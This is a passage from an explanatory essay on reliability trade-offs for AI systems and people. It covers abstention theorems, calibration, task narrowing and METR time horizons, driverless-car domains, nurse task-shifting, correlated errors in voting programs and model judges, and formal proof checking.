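This version assumes that A always finishes, but the full proof doesn't need that assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through networks, and checking whether a program ever does something harmful. A weaker form of the result also holds for systems that only have to be calibrated to within 25 percentage points. Such a system must decline to judge at least one program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

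The result is less damaging than it sounds, because it shows only that each accurate system has some problems it can't solve, and the ones in the proof refer to the system itself. According to the paper, an accurate system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. Training A to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because the improved system has another program that it can't handle. Choosing a weaker system doesn't remove it either, because that system would face the same kind of program and also decline many ordinary questions.

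The person's advantage over A also comes from an assumption, not from greater skill. A could derive that G stops if A is accurate, but it can't assume its own accuracy to conclude that G stops. People who trust A can make that assumption, but their proof fails if A is inaccurate.

People can face a similar limit. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and take the sentence "Alice will never say that this sentence is true." She can't say that it is true, because that would make it false, so it is true. Colleagues who trust her can say so. Real people mostly avoid this limit because they sometimes say false things. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's work shows that no machine can match the human mind, but a standard objection is that people can't be sure their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than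 machines in general.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

The other result concerns rewording. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) call a system a consistent reasoner if it correctly answers all the sentences that describe the same problem. They prove that, for some collections of simple arithmetic problems, any AI that always answers and accepts every wording will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. The paradox is that an AI that accepts only one wording of each problem can get the same problems right every time.

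In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that may deliver the drug at different rates, and the task is to minimise the treatment time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any split between the two is correct.

The difficulty is that a question may state the rates as computer programs that produce ever more accurate approximations, as Turing did with numbers in 1936. If the two rates agree to a thousand decimal places, they might be equal or might differ at the next place, and the AI can't wait forever to find out.

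In simplified form, the proof builds a question that exploits this. The programs that describe the rates contain a copy of the AI's code and run it on the question. While the AI is still thinking, they produce the same digits for both rates. Once it favours the first treatment, they make the second slightly faster, and vice versa, so whatever the AI answers is wrong. A question like this needs to be only a few thousand characters longer than the AI's code.

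The narrow AI avoids the trap because the collection contains only one problem with equal rates. If that problem always has the same wording, a programmer can store its answer. For every other problem, the AI compares digits until they differ.

According to the same paper, no separate checker can reliably detect these errors, even if it has a correct solution to compare with, since a problem may have several. A checker that uses randomness does no better than a coin toss on at least some questions. A trustworthy system therefore has to be able to give up. The paper shows that such a system exists for these problems. It is given a time limit, and when time runs out it either gives a correct answer with a proof or replies "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem that has a single solution.

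Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a human-level AI can't be "almost sure". Their result is about the worst case over infinitely many questions, so a system could still be right 99.9% of the time on the questions customers ask. The result also doesn't concern ordinary rewording. A model can correctly compare two people's heights however someone phrases the question, as long as the question gives the heights as plain numbers.

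People can't read infinitely many digits either, so a mathematician who had to answer every such question would sometimes be wrong. The paper argues that people cope by trying for a while and then admitting they don't know, and that a person who always has an answer doesn't deserve trust.

The two theorems show that a general system that never makes mistakes must sometimes decline to answer. Neither gives an error rate that a buyer could use or a reason to choose a weaker model of the same kind.

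### Forecasters, doctors and referral

How well people know when to decline depends heavily on their job. Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In a 1977 study, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when official US forecasters gave a particular chance of rain, it rained about that often.

Forecasters have the advantage of finding out the next day whether they were right. Their incentives also matter, as they do for AI models. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so the broadcaster had a reason to exaggerate low probabilities.

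Doctors often get slower and less certain feedback, and some studies have found them badly calibrated. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) asked doctors to estimate the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. When doctors put the chance at 80% to 90%, fewer than one in five of the patients had it. The doctors may have deliberately estimated high, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

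Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 doctors two easier and two harder cases to diagnose. Accuracy fell from 55% on the easier cases to 6% on the harder ones, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A hospital that told these doctors to refer every case where their confidence was below 6 would have missed many of their mistakes. The small models that were 80% to 100% sure of everything had a similar fault.

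Michael Barnett and colleagues (2012) found that the share of visits to American doctors that ended in a referral rose from 4.8% in 1999 to 9.3% in 2009. Referral can change the diagnosis. A 2017 study of 286 patients referred by primary care providers to the Mayo Clinic found that the final diagnosis was distinctly different from the original for 21%, more precise for 66%, and the same for 12%. These patients were probably harder to diagnose than most, so the 21% figure isn't an error rate for ordinary practice.

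Referral reduces errors only if the person who receives the difficult cases gets more of them right than the model would have. In the earlier example, the model declined 20 questions and would have got 8 of them right. If a clerk gets 15 right, total errors fall from 20 to 13. If the clerk also gets only 8 right, the firm has paid for the clerk's time and still has 20 errors. A good filter refers hard cases, so a firm should measure the clerk's accuracy on those cases rather than on the clerk's usual work.

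## Narrowing the task

Besides letting a person or AI model decline individual questions, an employer can limit in advance the kinds of work they get. A new bookkeeper might handle only domestic invoices, and a shop might send its AI model only questions about delivery dates. Both are as capable as before but have fewer ways to go wrong.

How much narrowing helps depends on which tasks the agent fails at. Agent B from the first section fails only at the tenth task, so narrowing can remove all its errors. It does not help Agent A, which is equally likely to fail at any task.

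### Floridi's conjecture

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, turned the idea that narrow systems can be surer into a formula. For an AI system M that takes inputs from a set I and produces outputs in a set O, he defines certainty C and scope S as

$$C(M) = 1-\sup_{x\in I}\Pr\left[f_M(x)\neq \text{Spec}(x)\right], \qquad S(M) = K(I)+K(O).$$

Spec(x) is the correct answer to input x, so certainty is one minus the chance of error on the worst possible input. By this definition Agent A has a certainty of 0.9. Agent B has a certainty of zero, which rises to 1 if it never gets the tenth task. K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. The conjecture is that for every "sufficiently expressive" AI system,

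$$C(M)\cdot S(M)\leq k,$$

where k is the same constant for all systems and is less than 1.

Floridi gives a pocket calculator as an example of a system with high certainty and low scope, but even a calculator violates the inequality. If it never makes a mistake, its certainty is 1, so its scope would have to be below 1. But scope is measured in bits, and a program that lists the ten digits takes at least one bit in theory and dozens in practice. In a footnote, Floridi says the conjecture isn't about trivial devices with extremely restricted domains, which may exempt the calculator. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, is another of his examples of high certainty and is harder to exempt. Describing the language Coq accepts takes thousands of bits, so the inequality would limit its certainty to less than 0.001.

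A larger constant wouldn't solve the problem, because a large enough computerised phone directory would exceed any constant. Engineers can verify that a directory with a million names and numbers always returns the listed number, so its certainty is 1. Names and numbers follow few patterns, so the shortest program that produces them all runs to millions of bits, and a bigger directory needs a longer one. Floridi could exempt directories too, but the conjecture would then need a clear account of which systems it covers.

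Narrowing a set of inputs can increase its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest description. "Any text of up to a million characters" describes a very broad set of inputs in a few words. A list of 5,000 approved product names is a much narrower set, but its description has to include the names. A shop that restricts its model to that list has narrowed the task in the ordinary sense but increased K(I).

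Floridi reports that Alberto Messina, who found errors in an earlier version, suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity in the formula with Shannon's measure of information. Floridi agrees that this would be more practical. In *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), Generoso Immediato objects that nobody can apply the conjecture, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Immediato also argues that the conjecture treats an AI system as self-contained, when in practice its reliability depends on the people and organisations around it.

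The informal idea is better supported than the formula. Floridi says that if he had to choose, he would expect the trade-off to be an empirical regularity rather than a theorem. There are many examples of it, including the planners that guarantee correct plans but can't read an email. None of this supports buying a weaker model. A small language model has the same scope as a large one, because it accepts the same text and can write the same kinds of reply. Even if the conjecture were true, it would set the same limit on the certainty of both, and the small model would probably be further below it.

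### Measuring scope by the length of a task

An employer can easily give out shorter jobs, even though nobody can directly measure a system's Kolmogorov complexity. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has measured how much shorter jobs help. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person, and the model itself usually needs much less.

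The method is as follows:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Each model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

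The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

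The gap between the two horizons can be much wider than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. To raise its success rate from 50% to 80%, an employer had to give it tasks about one-tenth as long.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. It therefore resembled Agent B on about two-thirds of the tasks and Agent A on the others. An employer who found out which tasks were in the first third could assign it only those,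 without having to choose shorter tasks.

### What higher success rates cost

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that for every minute of work, measured in human time, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

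$$2^{-t/T},$$

and the longest task it can complete with probability p is T × log₂(1/p). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 81% of the time on two-hour tasks.

METR's own curve has the form

$$\frac{1}{1+(t/T)^{\beta}},$$

where β is a slope that METR estimates separately for each model. The smaller β is, the more an employer has to shorten tasks for the same gain in reliability.

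Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, known as a Weibull, to METR's data. The chance of success on this curve is 2 to the power of −(t/T)ᵏ. This is the constant-rate model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6.

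The table applies these curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Two columns use METR's curve, with slopes calculated from its figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6.

| Success required | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, slope of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.9 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.6 hours |
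| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 seconds | 1 second |

Everything below the first row is extrapolation. The curves differ by a factor of about three at 80% and more than thirty at 99%, and the data aren't enough to determine which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". An employer who needs 99% success can safely conclude only that the tasks must be much shorter than 27 hours, and will have to test the model on those tasks.

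The slope for Opus 4.6 may be partly an artefact of how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by flattening. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

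The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how fast they double.

Switching to a newer model can improve reliability as much as shortening the task. Under the constant-rate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has about a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, and an AI model with a 27-hour horizon has about a 97% chance. A buyer who went back to the older model hoping for fewer surprises would have to shorten the task to about two minutes to reach 97%.

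### Whether people fall off in the same way

People's success seems to fall more slowly than AI models' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Hamilton's estimate of k is about 0.37 for people and 0.6 for AI models.

| Length of task | AI model (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
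|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |

If these curves are right, narrowing the task helps a model more than it helps a person with the same horizon. This may be because people are better at noticing and repairing their own earlier mistakes, which matters most on long jobs. But Ord points out that the human figures combine people of different ability. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the stronger people, so the combined curve would flatten even if each person had a constant failure rate.

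### Cutting a long job into pieces

Under the constant-rate model, an employer doesn't make a long job more likely to succeed just by dividing it into pieces. An AI model with a 27-hour horizon has about a 97.5% chance of getting each hour of a 27-hour job right, but its chance of getting all 27 hours right is still 50%. Dividing the job helps if somebody can recognise a failed piece and have the model redo it. With one retry for each piece, the chance of finishing the whole job rises to about 98%, if the second attempt's errors are independent of the first's.

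Many long jobs are hard to divide. METR chooses tasks that nobody can trivially split, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Somebody also has to decide how to divide the job and then combine the results, which may be the hardest part of the work.

### Length is a rough guide to everyday work

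Models do much worse on the jobs people give them than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how the company's researchers use AI agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks.

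In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Naam estimated the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI. Some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anyone, which would make these horizons look too short. Still, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much office work. A firm that used the 80% row of the table to predict how models would perform on its own work could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

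The kind of task can matter more than its length. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. A manager with these figures would do better to hand the agents all the checks and none of that coding than to set one time limit for both.

### Driverless cars on mapped streets

Driverless taxis are probably the best-measured case of a capable AI system with a deliberately restricted task. Engineers call the restrictions an operational design domain, which can specify the streets, speeds, weather and times of day a vehicle is built for. SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, distinguishes a car that needs no driver within such a domain (level 4) from one that needs no driver anywhere (level 5). Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs level 4 taxis in areas it has mapped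 in detail.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2024) compared 7.1 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same areas. Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo staff on a separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles.

| Measure | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a reported injury, per million miles | 0.6 | 2.8 |
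| Property damage claims over 25.3 million miles | 9 | 78 expected |
| Bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles | 2 | 26 expected |

A follow-up by Kusano's team covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, so even this study was too small to support strong conclusions about fatal crashes.

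Waymo has a stake in these results, although it must report crashes to the federal government, which publishes them. The human drivers were on similar roads in the same cities, so easy streets don't explain the gap. The studies show that a restricted system can beat people at the restricted task. But they didn't compare Waymo's cars inside and outside their domain, so it's unclear how much of the cars' safety comes from the restriction.

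Even on mapped streets, events that the designers hadn't fully anticipated have caused serious trouble. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and carried out the usual response of pulling over. That is sensible after nearly any other collision, but the woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors gave up on the taxi business the following year.

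During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and the company suspended the service. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what it has detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies fell behind.

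A company can easily underestimate the staff it needs for such a day. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every hundred hours, and each request takes a staff member three minutes. On average, less than one staff member is busy. If a blackout makes every car need help once every ten minutes, 300 are busy. The fallback works as long as cars reach the edge of their domain one at a time, but a citywide event brings them all there at once.

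### Nurses working to a protocol

Health services have tried the same trade with people. In task-shifting, they train nurses or lay workers to do part of a doctor's job under a written protocol that also specifies when to refer a patient. These workers have less medical training than doctors, so the services are choosing both less capability and a narrower task.

South Africa tested this with HIV treatment, for which it had far too few doctors. In a trial by Ian Sanne and colleagues (2010), nurses monitored some of the 812 patients starting treatment and doctors monitored the rest. Lara Fairall and colleagues (2012) studied a larger programme in 31 clinics, some of which let nurses prescribe the drugs.

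| Trial and outcome | Nurses | Doctors, or usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Sanne: treatment failed | 48% | 44% |
| Fairall: died, among patients not yet on treatment | 20% | 19% |
| Fairall: virus suppressed after a year, among patients already on treatment | 71% | 70% |

Chance could explain all three differences. Sanne's team had decided in advance to accept nurses' care if its failure rate was clearly no more than 40% higher than that of doctors' care. The estimated failure rate was 9% higher, with a confidence interval from 11% lower to 33% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large loss of quality but not a moderate one.

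Results from general practice in richer countries are similar. Miranda Laurant and colleagues (2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials in which nurses took over work from primary care doctors. Patients treated by nurses had about the same or slightly better health and were slightly more satisfied, though consultations took longer.

These trials come closest to supporting the everyday belief that a less capable worker can be as dependable as a more capable one. Narrowing the task made up for the nurses' shorter training, but it didn't make them more dependable than the doctors. The health service gained more people who could give the treatment, but it still needed doctors for the patients nurses had to refer under the protocol. A clinic that copied the protocol but had no doctor to call would be running a different system from the one in the trials.

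### The edge of the domain

A narrow system is only as reliable as the mechanism that keeps other work away from it. Some boundaries are easy to enforce. A car can compare its position with a map, and a payment system can reject any refund over $50. It's much harder to tell whether an email is only about delivery when the customer mentions in the last line that the parcel contained somebody else's medicine.

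Suppose a model makes one mistake in a thousand on delivery questions and gets everything else wrong. A shop receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are about other things, and a filter catches 90% of those 50. The five that get through produce five mistakes, while the 950 delivery questions produce about one. The shop's error rate is about six times the rate it measured in tests on delivery questions, and improving the model's answers about delivery would hardly change it. A stricter filter would catch more of the 50 but would also turn away more delivery questions.

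Recognising the edge of a narrow task is often a broad task in itself, since almost anything can turn up there. Floridi's proposed design for an autonomous vehicle has this difficulty because it combines a braking controller that engineers have proved correct with a neural network that interprets the camera images. The proof covers what the brakes do once the network has reported an obstacle. If the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the car doesn't brake, even though the controller is working as proved.

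### Errors that remain on easy work

Narrowing also stops helping once the remaining errors have little to do with difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models still make occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In one of its alternative curves, METR assumes that a model fails at least 0.5% of the time, however short the task. If that is right, no task is short enough for 99.9% success, so the last row of the table has no answer. METR based the figure loosely on research estimating that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, so people have a minimum failure rate too.

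There may also be a range in which shorter tasks are hardly easier for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time people need. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. An employer who cuts five-hour jobs down to 30 minutes can therefore expect a large gain in reliability, but little more from cutting them again to two minutes.

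## Checking the output

Some errors remain no matter how narrow the task is, but an employer can have someone check the work before anyone relies on it. A shop might ask a second clerk to review each refund, or use one AI model to check another's replies. The clerk or model doing the work stays as capable as before, and any guarantee comes from the check.

### Second opinions

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading textbook. All three are then wrong together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of all cases.

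| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

No number of judges brings the last column below 5%.

Asking one model several times has the same limit, because repetition reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. The majority answer from three runs is wrong 2.8% of the time for Agent A, but still 10% of the time for Agent B.

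Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. If n votes have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes an entry in a mathematics competition for AI models, gives the example of eight tries with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 votes. The entry tried to make its model's errors more varied by giving each try a different strategy, such as working backwards. This didn't work. Changes to the prompt moved the score by about two points either way, while switching from a smaller model to a larger one, with eight tries each, raised it by eight.

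### Programs written apart

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to get extremely reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Some argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. This was an unusually pure form of the everyday belief that capability can be traded for guarantees, because every program involved could be mediocre.

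Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

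Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. Even the student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several faults that others had too.

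The study had limits, since the programmers were students and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Advocates of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote a program in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated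 the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. If the programs' errors had been independent, though, the average group would have failed less than once. A buyer could have done better without voting by choosing a program from OpenAI's Codex that had passed the first 200 tests, because none of those ever failed.

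Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that two versions fail independently at the failure rates aircraft require, because joint failures would be too rare to show up in any feasible test.

A second version of a program can also raise an alarm instead of casting a vote. Knight and Leveson describe railway software in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turns the signals red if two programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnects the system that controls the flaps, and the crew can land without it. This approach requires a safe state to fall back on, and it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

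### Whether abler models err more alike

AI models are trained on much of the same text, so we should expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as capability rises, and that harder questions explain little of the effect.

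Small models share errors too. When they gave rough numerical estimates in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases.

These shared errors make panels of models much less useful than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main test, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other tests, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of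 the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so part of the error may be reasonable disagreement, but Kohli's comparable figure for human judges was 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

Copies of a model are even less useful as additional judges than different models are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten different model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that their errors had an average correlation of 0.24. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

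Choosing models that differ from each other modestly reduces errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different two models' writing is by how poorly their answers compress together. Groups of five models chosen to differ by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

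Choosing by family is less dependable. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge claims as true or false. Taking the two from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted barely moved, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, it rose slightly. The reason lies in the formula for the chance that both are wrong,

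$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Correlation is only one part of it, and the error rates affect both terms.

A buyer can use the same formula to interpret the finding that more capable models make more similar errors. The error rates and correlations in this table are invented.

| Model and its checker | Error rates | Correlation | Both wrong | Model's errors the checker exposes | Correct answers it disputes, as a share of all cases |
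|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, checked by weak | 30% and 30% | 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% | 16.8% |
| Strong, checked by strong | 10% and 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 3.6% |
| Strong, checked by weak | 10% and 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% | 56% | 25.6% |

Two strong models let fewer errors through than two weak ones, even though the second strong model catches a smaller share of the first one's errors. The finding is therefore a reason to trust agreement between strong models less, but not a reason to use weaker models for the work. The last row shows that a weaker model can still be useful as a checker, because it makes different mistakes. However, it disputes a correct answer in a quarter of all cases, and someone has to review each of them.

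### Radiologists and an AI model reading together

One might expect a person and a machine to share fewer errors than two machines. The largest test of such a pairing is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to screening in which an AI system decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers spot suspicious areas.

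| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all found then or before the next screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes that imply screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Chance could explain the 12% difference in cancers between screenings, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The AI group still met the trial's standard, which allowed the rate to be up to 20% worse. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises the number detected without helping anyone.

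The trial suggests that a hospital can improve on two human readers with less human work. An interim report by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023 found a 44% reduction in readings. The AI system directed the second human opinion to the scans that most needed one, rather than casting a vote itself. A simple majority rule can't direct opinions in this way. But the trial didn't measure how independent the AI system's errors were from the radiologists', and a radiologist who can see the system's marks doesn't give a fully separate opinion.

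### Why a check can be worth more than a vote

In many panels, a member has the right answer but is outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. With an easy and certain way to recognise a right answer, the 15 models together would have scored 98.4%.

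There would still be a ceiling, as Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with 67 models. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330, or 5.2%. Any method that picks one of their answers can therefore score at most 94.8%. (Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the 17, since they make every model look wrong at once.)

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, sets out what a check adds. Suppose a producer is right with probability p, and the check passes a share β of right answers and α of wrong ones. If the check's own mistakes don't depend on the producer's, an answer that passes is right with probability r, where

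$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The table compares a perfect check with one that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The producer keeps trying until an answer passes.

| Producer's success rate | Passed answers that are right, imperfect check | Passed answers that are right, perfect check | Average tries with the perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 100% | 100 |
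| 50% | 95% | 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 100% | 1.1 |

An imperfect check doesn't make a bad producer reliable, because its many wrong answers have many chances to get through. If the check is perfect, the producer's reliability affects only how many tries it needs. Even a producer that is wrong 99% of the time is then usable, provided that its tries really vary. Without that variation, it could keep failing forever, as Agent B could on the tenth task.

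### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics has a nearly perfect check. In the language Lean, a mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step.

1. Somebody writes the theorem as a formal statement, using definitions that go back to a few basic axioms.
2. Somebody or something produces a proof, by any method at all.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If one doesn't, it rejects the proof.

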